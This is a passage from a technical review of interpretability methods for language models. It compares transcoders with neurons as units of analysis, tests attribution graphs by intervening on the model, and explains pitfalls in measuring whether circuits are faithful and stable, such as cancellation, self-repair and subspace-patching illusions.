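The penalty described earlier also depends on the size of a feature's decoder vectors, but this does little to discourage the shortcut. The penalty uses the norm of the concatenated vectors, which grows by a factor of only $\sqrt{N}$ if a feature writes equally long vectors to $N$ layers, and the tanh flattens the growth further. Suppose a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. Writing an equally long vector to a second layer raises the penalty to $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) = 0.89$, an increase of 0.13,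 whereas a new feature in the second layer would add 0.76.

The researchers who built the network propose adding up the lengths of the vectors instead. In the same example, the second vector would then raise the penalty by 0.20, to $\tanh(2) = 0.96$, which is still much less than the penalty for a new feature. This may be why another researcher, who tried the change on CLTs for Alibaba's Qwen 3, saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. A different proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would limit how many steps a feature can skip and reduce the compute needed for training, but the model could no longer represent a long amplification chain with one feature.

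One critic objected that unfaithful circuits matter only if they make wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on values other than +1 and −1. The hand-made table fails such a test. If $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the network computes $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, but the table gives $i = 0$ because the four features that write to $i$ all have a value of zero.

The researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, but a description of how one works would be wrong about the other. This difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a model worked out an intermediate step or recalled the answer, but not to someone who only wants to predict the model's answers.

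### Preliminary evidence from language models

The same researchers looked for signs of this problem in two language models. For GPT-2 small, they trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on the same 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. This fits the explanation, because early features can write to the most layers. But not all CLTs have this pattern, as the joint review reports that the number of active features generally increased from layer to layer before dropping sharply in the last few.

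The write-up also compares graphs for Gemma-2-2B by adding up each layer's positive contributions to the most likely next token. All layers contributed similar amounts with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), but nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The text gives the number of prompts as 60, but a figure caption gives 45. The two kinds of transcoder also came from different research groups, so differences in training may have affected the result. Some shift towards early layers would appear even if the CLT represented the model accurately, because a CLT feature can write to many layers but all of its contribution is counted at the layer where it starts.

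For one prompt in the same study, the PLT and CLT graphs suggest different explanations of Gemma's prediction. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the PLT graph, one group of features promotes words related to selling and another promotes present-tense verbs, which suggests that Gemma combines general knowledge of grammar with some memorised text. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the present-tense features, and its paths run mostly from the first two layers directly to features for "sell", which suggests pure memorisation.

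The present-tense features seem to be real. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them at moderate strength changed the model's answer from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect with an invented licence. Still, the researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right about this prompt and that the PLTs could have added structure that the model doesn't use.

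### Numbers turned into lookup tables

Some distortions affect both kinds of transcoder. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix, where distance along the axis represents a number's size and the angle represents its position in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit. A model could then add numbers by combining angles, much as moving a clock hand forward 5 hours from 9 brings it to 2. In the joint review, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen point out that attribution graphs for addition don't recover this structure, and instead contain lookup features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not its geometry, so 36 and 37 can activate unrelated features even if they are neighbours on the helix.

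Lookup features are not always a distortion, however. *Circuit Tracing* shows that a single feature cannot represent a sum in one step. A feature's pre-activation $p$ adds separate contributions from the two numbers, so

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for $1+4$ and $2+3$, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature is then also active for $1+3$ or $2+4$, neither of which equals 5. An intermediate step is therefore necessary. The model's own neurons have a similar constraint, so the model may also need lookup-like units.

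Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares CLT features with neurons more directly. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT on GPT-2 small and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones across many starting years. Some CLT features are much narrower. One contributes only for starting years ending in 06 to 14, and another only for those ending in 11. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promotes two-digit endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Another favours even numbers when the starting year is odd.

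Goodfire concludes that the CLT finds relevant features but gives a somewhat messier picture than the neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the CLT features came from a single prompt, while the earlier researchers chose neurons using many prompts. Averaging over more prompts might have removed some of the odd features.

### The case for neurons

Neurons need no extra training, and a graph made of them needs no error nodes because nothing has to be reconstructed. Researchers turned to learned features because individual neurons seemed too numerous and too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues questioned this view with experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

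Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong numbers as "neurons". Those studies often used the MLP outputs, whose individual coordinates have no special role because the MLP's second matrix has already mixed the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, and the resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Switching to RelP, the faster attribution method described earlier, closed the gap. When they kept a circuit of about 200 neurons and set everything else in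 the MLPs to its average value, the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb. Setting only those 200 neurons to their averages almost removed that preference.

*Circuit Tracing* had found neurons much worse than either kind of transcoder, but its baseline set all neurons below a chosen activation to zero. Arora and colleagues object that nobody had tried the simpler comparison, which keeps the same tracing method and replaces the CLT features with all the neurons. Their own circuits have few nodes but many edges. Starting from 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to preserve over 80% of the behaviour. For the question about Dallas, they excluded 12 neurons by hand, and automatic tracing then found 257 important ones. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They acknowledge that a reasonably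 complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Whether a typical neuron has a clear meaning is a separate question. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation range) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The essay argues that apparently unrelated meanings often grow out of one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. The figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

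In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what neurons write as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. The study also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts.

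Neurons can be readable and still be too numerous for a compact graph. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised "expert" parts of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models using the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

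The Haiku CLT averages only 235 active features per token, but its reconstruction error is 21.7%. The figure of 286,000 is consistent with the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because those 200 explain one choice between two verb forms, while the larger number preserves the model's predictions about ordinary text.

### Which units suit which question

CLTs are most useful for getting a readable overview of an unfamiliar prompt, especially if many layers repeat the same signal. However, the absence of an intermediate step from a CLT graph is weak evidence that the model skips it. PLTs are better suited to questions about intermediate steps and take less compute to train, but their graphs have longer paths and lose more influence to errors. A step that appears only in the PLT graph is a good candidate for an experiment on the original model.

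Neurons are a reasonable choice of unit when no good transcoder exists, when reconstruction errors hide the relevant part of the computation, or when researchers want to compare versions of a model during training without fitting a new dictionary for each one. They can also be useful without a graph. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and that they steered models about as well as trained methods did. However, fully explaining one answer takes more grouping and labelling with neurons. If the computation depends on a shape such as the number helix, researchers may need to study many neurons or features together, because no single unit represents the whole shape.

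## Testing a graph by changing the model's internals

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which is built to match the original model on one prompt. The two models may still respond differently when an experimenter changes something inside both. Mechanistic faithfulness is how similarly they respond to such changes, and a high replacement score doesn't guarantee it.

A graph is therefore a set of hypotheses, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* treats circuit tracing as a tool for generating them. If the graph has a strong positive edge from "Texas" features to "say Austin" features, suppressing the "Texas" features in the original model should weaken the "say Austin" features and make "Austin" a less likely output.

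### The Dallas test

The graph for the Dallas prompt has two main branches. One runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and the other from "capital" features to features that promote naming a capital. The branches meet at features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they ran any interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

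The first experiments suppressed one group of features at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting the features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The model's outputs also changed in sensible ways, to other state capitals when "Dallas" was suppressed and to words that were not capitals when "say a capital" was suppressed.

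In the second experiment, Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the corresponding "California" features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps needed stronger activation when the new features didn't represent a US state.

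The swap is the more informative of the two experiments. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, changing its representation of the state should not produce the capital of California. The result is good evidence that the model can combine a state with the request for a capital, and that the "Texas" features represent the state. It doesn't show how much this route contributed to the original answer. The memorised shortcut may still have favoured "Austin" during the swap but been outweighed by the strongly activated California features.

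### Which effects are really a test

Changing a cross-layer feature is more complicated than changing a neuron, because the feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3, and the original model's layer 3 partly depends on layer 2's output. If we alter what the feature writes to both layers and let the model run normally, layer 3's output changes twice, once because of our edit and once because of its altered input.

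*Circuit Tracing* avoids double counting with constrained patching. The experimenter chooses a range of layers, computes what every MLP in that range would output with the feature changed, and fixes those outputs in advance. The model then runs freely from the end of the range, except that its attention weights keep their original values. However, this method also blocks indirect effects within the range.

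It also makes some results true by construction. Suppose feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. The edge from A to B is a fixed linear effect, so B falls almost automatically when we suppress A, and if B lies within the patched range, it is guaranteed to match the graph. The responses of C and the word are the real test. For the Dallas prompt, the drop in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas" may therefore be weak evidence, while the change in the answer is much stronger. Lindsey and colleagues also consider effects on the model's output the most important validation.

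Experimenters also have to choose how strong an intervention to make. Setting features to zero often changes the output too little, so they multiply the features' activations by negative numbers instead, and they sometimes activate new features well above their usual level. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so a stronger intervention is needed to compensate. In the acronym example, suppressing the one feature that promotes A in second position had a minor effect at a multiplier of −1 and a clear effect at −5.

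An addition experiment in *Circuit Tracing* shows how precise the graph's predictions are. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers "36+59=" with 95. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, which has the same last digit as 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Both results support the graph's separation of the last digit and the rough size of the sum into different paths, but they don't establish a rule for predicting the exact wrong answer.

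### The same test in other models

Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They chose a multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, and were able to change the model's top answer with every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model answered with the capitals of other states. They also found one neuron, active on "is" in statements about state capitals, that could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

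A group of neurons with a plausible label may not have a large effect on the output. *ADAG* also steered groups of neurons in this model. When it steered the group labelled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" was still the most likely answer at 52.7%, followed by "Oklahoma" at 22.1%. When it steered a group labelled "western state capitals", the probability of "Austin" was 96.5%. Many groups in that graph have labels about other states and hardly affect the output.

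The largest set of swaps comes from Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They worked with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and let attention respond to the changes, which makes a success stronger evidence than in an experiment with fixed attention. They started from prompts about each of the other 49 states and tried to redirect the answer to "Austin":

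| How they chose the features | Successful swaps out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Automatic grouping | 40 |
| Human grouping for Texas, automatic for the other state | 38 |
| Most influential features in the graph, about 100 per swap | 6 |
| Random features, matched for number and layer | 0 |

The random features serve as a control, because any large disturbance can stop a model from giving its usual answer. In three of the four kinds of question that Birardi and Paulo tested, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but almost never produced the intended new answer. Losing "Austin" after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the features represented Texas. General damage is a much less plausible explanation when the model answers "Sacramento" instead.

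Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, 72.8% of the swaps succeeded, compared with 0.7% for random features. This rate favors the method because it counts the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair and includes a search for a strength that works. Changing the city, state and capital features together was the best choice for only 15% of pairs. Success also depended on the subject, with a rate of 77.8% for book authors and 18.9% for painters' first names.

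### How well graphs predict changes overall

Case studies test a few chosen paths. *Circuit Tracing* checks whole graphs by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how much the activation of each later feature changes. It then compares these changes with the ablated feature's influence on the later feature through all paths in the graph. The average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.72, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Few pairs had a large predicted influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

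This is a good result, with two qualifications. Influence is unsigned, so the team compared it with the absolute size of each change. The correlation therefore doesn't test whether the graph correctly predicts an increase or a decrease. The team also patched each feature over three layers, starting from its own, so some of the agreement may come from direct effects that the procedure guarantees.

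A stricter test compares the local replacement model with the original. The team made the same change in both models, at a single token position, and recorded how the residual stream changed in each later layer. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two figures are consistent, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have a squared distance of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ times their squared length. In a more detailed breakdown for the 18-layer model's largest CLT, the cosine was between 0.6 and 0.8.

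The errors compound in later layers. The predicted direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, and the predicted size can be severely wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The team suspects the cause is the normalisation denominators, which the local replacement model holds constant. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream longer also increases the denominator, which limits the effect on later layers. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines, and their error was lower after one layer but grew slightly faster over several layers.

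These results are hard to reconcile with the success of the case studies. One reason may be that the case studies tested the graph less strictly. In most of them, the team changed several features at once and checked only whether other groups of features and the output moved in the expected direction. The team usually tried several layers and reported the one where the change had the largest effect. In principle, a graph predicts how changing any single feature at any layer would affect any other feature. The team concludes that its circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level but could be improved substantially.

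The case studies are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this difficult to quantify. They ran validation experiments after choosing the interesting cases, so we can't infer from the success of those experiments how often the graph for an arbitrary prompt would pass similar tests.

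### Circuit faithfulness and completeness

Researchers who study a whole task usually test the circuit as a unit instead of changing one feature group at a time. The circuit faithfulness formula given earlier measures what survives when we ablate everything outside the circuit $C$. Circuit completeness puts the rest of the model, $\bar{C}$, in place of $C$, so it measures what survives when we ablate the circuit itself:

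$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{M(\bar{C}) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{full}) - M(\varnothing)}$$

Arora and colleagues use both measures. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a low value is good here, while a high value is good for an attribution graph's completeness score. The figures below are invented.

| Part of the model left intact | "Austin" minus "Sacramento" logit |
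|---|---|
| Everything | 4.0 |
| Only the circuit | 3.3 |
| Everything except the circuit | 1.9 |
| Nothing | 0.5 |

The ablations together remove $4.0 - 0.5 = 3.5$. Faithfulness is $(3.3 - 0.5)/3.5 = 0.8$, and completeness is $(1.9 - 0.5)/3.5 = 0.4$. The circuit alone can produce 80% of the preference for "Austin", and the rest of the model can produce 40% without it. These percentages add up to more than 100%, which is a sign of redundancy.

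In the earlier toy function, either of two routes is enough to produce the full output, so a circuit containing only one route has a perfect faithfulness of 1 but the worst completeness, also 1. If the output required both routes, the same circuit would score 0 on both measures, which is the worst faithfulness and the best completeness. A circuit can therefore do well on one measure and fail completely on the other. Even good values on both are not conclusive, since they can result from effects of the ablation itself.

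For this reason, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports a removal score called "kill" alongside faithfulness. The score is the damage from patching the circuit divided by the damage from patching all the candidate components. With the invented figures, it would be $(4.0 - 1.9)/3.5 = 0.6$, which is 1 minus the completeness.

### Measures that disagree

Papers use the word "faithfulness" for several calculations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the model and the circuit, so 0 is the best value. The paper also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of equally many edges, and every circuit does better than all 100 of its random sets. This is a useful minimum check, but it doesn't show that a circuit is close to the best one.

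An average can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 6 on one prompt and −1 on another, where it gives the wrong answer. A circuit gives 3 and 2, and ablating everything gives 0 on both. The model and the circuit both average 2.5, so the circuit's faithfulness is exactly 1, even though it answers the second prompt correctly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) catches this by scoring the circuit against the model's own answer instead of the correct one.

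A circuit's score also depends on the prompts used to find and test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 on one version of the task and tests them on others. With edge attribution patching, the scores range from −0.85 to 0.42. On ordinary two-person sentences, a circuit found on those same sentences scores 0.07, while one found on a version with letters scores 0.42. A circuit that fails on a new version of a task may therefore have failed on the original version too, so its failure doesn't necessarily show that it generalises poorly.

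Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their proof covers explanations that point to parts of the input, rather than circuits, but two of the criteria closely resemble the circuit measures. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when we keep only the selected words, so a smaller drop is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when we delete them, so a larger drop is better. The third, infidelity, is the average squared error when we use the attribution scores to predict how the output changes.

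Suppose a classifier gives the review "superb, moving and never dull" a 0.9 probability of being positive. One explanation selects "superb" and the other selects "never".

| Selected word | Score with only this word | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "never" | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Sufficiency favours "superb", which is positive on its own, while comprehensiveness favours "never", because removing it leaves "dull". Neither measurement is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which criterion to use, so evaluators have to justify their choice by the explanation's purpose. For circuits, faithfulness is the natural criterion for testing whether a small part of the model is enough for a behaviour, but completeness matters more for removing the behaviour.

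### Attribution scores and measured effects

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether agreement between attribution methods can substitute for interventions, which take more work. SHAP is a popular method based on Shapley values from game theory, which average a feature's contribution over the orders in which the features could be added.

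Xie and Al-Moubayed used sparse-autoencoder features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small and sentences from film reviews. They trained two probes, a linear classifier and a small neural network, to predict a review's sentiment from the features. They then used SHAP to assign each feature credit for each probe's prediction. Finally, they increased each of 116 features at the last token and measured how this changed GPT-2's likelihood of predicting "wonderful" relative to "awful".

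| Probe | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

The correlations for size are modest but statistically significant, and those for direction are not significant. SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another much better on the neural network, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Methods with similar assumptions can produce similar errors, so their agreement is poor evidence that a feature affects the model.

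An important weakness of the experiment is that it tested SHAP's explanations of the probes by intervening on GPT-2. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose between the two words, so SHAP could explain the probe correctly and still fail the test. The correlation of 0.72 in *Circuit Tracing* is not directly comparable, because the graph and interventions in that paper concerned the same model's computation. The SHAP results also cover only one model, layer and task.

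A further test used edits with a known effect. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, so no single feature stands out.

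### Whether the same circuit comes back

The circuit researchers find for a task also depends on which examples they use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample and ask how much it varies. They study three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, mostly with edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradients variants.

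Their main test was the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, so that each repeated some examples and left out others, and ran the whole discovery procedure on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. To compare two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, they used the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit:

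$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Inputs where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 edges share about 72 edges when the index is 0.561 and about 89 when it is 0.8. Surprisingly, resampling the same data changed the circuits more than new data or new wording did. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the particular edges are sensitive to sampling noise, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust. They didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

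Part of the variation across inputs comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge had a standard deviation across inputs that was often close to half the mean. Estimates from edge attribution patching varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. Even an exact result for one prompt may therefore differ considerably from the average for the task.

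Changing the method had the largest effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the Jaccard index between a circuit and the most typical one fell as low as 0.086 on a task about comparing years and 0.071 on indirect object identification. These circuits were very small. The 0.071 comes from circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge. The indirect-object circuits also gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of inputs, so this is partly a comparison between circuits that didn't work well.

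Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8. They also recommend varying the method's settings and the strength of the corruption, and disclosing when a circuit appears only under particular choices.

An unstable result doesn't prove that the model has several equally valid circuits, because better estimates or more data might remove some of the variation. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so the score could be low even if the same few important edges appear in every sample and only the minor ones change.

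## Explanations that pass the tests and are still wrong

A circuit can reappear in every bootstrap sample, score well on faithfulness and completeness, and still misdescribe the model. Most tests make a limited set of changes and then measure the output. An explanation that predicts those outputs will pass even if the model works differently.

### Harms that cancel

Suppose four components contribute +3, +2, −2 and +1 to the "Austin" minus "Sacramento" logit difference, for a total of 4. A search for a small circuit could keep +3 and +1 and ablate the other two. The circuit still gives 4, so its faithfulness is 1. Ablating the circuit leaves 2 − 2 = 0, so its completeness is 0. Both scores are perfect, yet the circuit omits two components that each move the output by 2, more than the +1 component it keeps.

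The problem is obvious with four components. With thousands, a search that rewards small circuits can find cancelling sets without anyone noticing. The proposed remedy is to vary which of the excluded components the experimenter ablates:

| Ablated, out of the two excluded components | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 0 |
| Only +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only −2 | 6 | 2 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 |

If the excluded components were irrelevant, every row would give 4. Random ablation samples from these rows. The four outputs average 4, so averaging the outputs hides the problem, but the average error is 1. Adversarial ablation uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging subset, which here gives an error of 2. To keep the worst error down to 1, the circuit needs three components: +3, +2 and −2.

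Researchers working on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, use both versions. Their adversary has to pick one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise on individual inputs and break even a correct circuit. One of these researchers suspects that cancellation also affects recent work on circuits of neurons, but has not checked.

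A replication of a pruning method for weight-sparse transformers, whose weights are mostly zero, showed that pruning can find a circuit for a rule the model had no reason to have learned. On prompts where the model must follow a name with "he" or "she", pruning found circuits of about 10 nodes. The experimenter then changed the targets to a nonsense rule, in which "is" was correct for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed this rule with over 95% accuracy.

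The replication also tested whether the circuits generalise the way the full model does. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. An experimenter can catch this error by testing prompts where the two rules give different answers, but has to think of the second rule first.

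Changing the type of ablation can also reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods, so *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several checks instead of a single score.

### Components that compensate

A component can also look unimportant when it is ablated alone. In the earlier invented example, zeroing head A removed only 0.6 of the 2.0 it contributed because head B made up the rest, as in the hydra effect that McGrath and colleagues measured. A researcher who ranked heads by ablation alone could leave head A out of the circuit, although it contributes most of the effect in an ordinary run.

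Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. The repair was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the head's original effect. A fixed factor therefore can't correct a measured total effect for self-repair.

The final normalisation is one source of repair. Suppose the full model's final vector has a component of 4 in the direction of the right answer, and dividing by the scale factor $\sigma = 2$ gives a logit of 2. A circuit that contributes only 2 gets the same logit if the ablations have also shrunk the vector so that $\sigma$ is 1. In the pruning replication, holding the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits for the same loss. This did not reliably produce better explanations, as the circuits generalised better in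 the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

Ablating components together can reveal a backup. In the example, zeroing both heads removes all 2.5 that they contribute in the intact run. If nothing compensates for head B, zeroing it alone removes 0.5, so the two separate losses add up to only 1.1. The gap between 1.1 and 2.5 shows compensation between the heads. However, testing every pair takes many runs, since GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs. Measuring direct effects takes fewer runs but doesn't show how the model would respond to an ablation.

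### Directions that activate a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction within an activation vector, because a concept may occupy one direction rather than a whole component. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the activations on two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B gives

$$z_B^{\text{patched}} = z_B + \left( v \cdot z_A - v \cdot z_B \right) v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace can change the answer through a pathway the model was not using. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, with $z_A = (1, 0)$ on prompt A and $z_B = (-1, 0)$ on prompt B. The first coordinate differs between the prompts, but no later component reads it. The second can change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. Copying the whole activation from A to B changes only the first coordinate,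 so the answer stays the same.

The experimenter now patches along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two projections differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is $(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$. The second coordinate is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the answer changes. The patch has used a difference in the first coordinate, which the model ignores, to change the second, which can affect the answer but is inactive on both prompts. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that $v$ carries the concept.

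MLPs have many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's second matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction whose patch has the desired effect, and it can find combinations like the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on indirect object identification, in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to matter very little. Patching the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

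They also describe a direction in the residual stream that passed further experiments on how the model uses it, and they consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion. The same mechanism may explain why editing a fact in a model can succeed even in layers that don't appear to store it. Patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a small change in the weights, and either can activate a dormant pathway.

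In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion also rules out explanations that its proponents accept, and that the examples were artefacts of how the directions were trained and evaluated. They also defended DAS by arguing that a direction that lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour is useful even if it activates an unused pathway (recounted in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). This justifies using DAS to steer a model, but not to explain how the model reached its original answer.

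*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains more generally how patching part of a vector can have a larger effect than patching all of it. To a first approximation, the effects of patching a vector's orthogonal parts add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. In the example, patching along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives $(0, -1)$. If the output is the second coordinate, patching along the two diagonals has effects of +1 and −1, and patching the whole vector has an effect of 0. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest of the vector has an opposite effect, so the larger effect doesn't show that the part isolates the concept more cleanly.

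Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last layer's output at the final position, where copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. For film reviews in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a DAS direction trained with the usual cross-entropy loss moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the input did. The ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 across six small models. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the effect grows, so training favors directions that overshoot. When they changed only the objective, to a squared error aimed at the effect of the real input, the excess mostly disappeared across 14 models.

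In earlier layers, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than whole-vector patching at most places, including some where whole-vector patching had no significant effect. Most of the extra effect came through changes in attention weights, which attribution graphs hold constant. The practical remedy is to report, next to every learned effect, the effect of patching the whole vector at the same place, which requires no training.

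### The right output by another route

Explanations of image classifiers often rank pixels by importance. In an insertion test, the experimenter starts from a blank image, adds the pixels in order of rank, and tracks the model's confidence in its original answer. A good ranking restores confidence quickly. Zhang and McMillan (2025) point out in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that the model may reach the same answer on the partial image using different internal features than it used on the full image.

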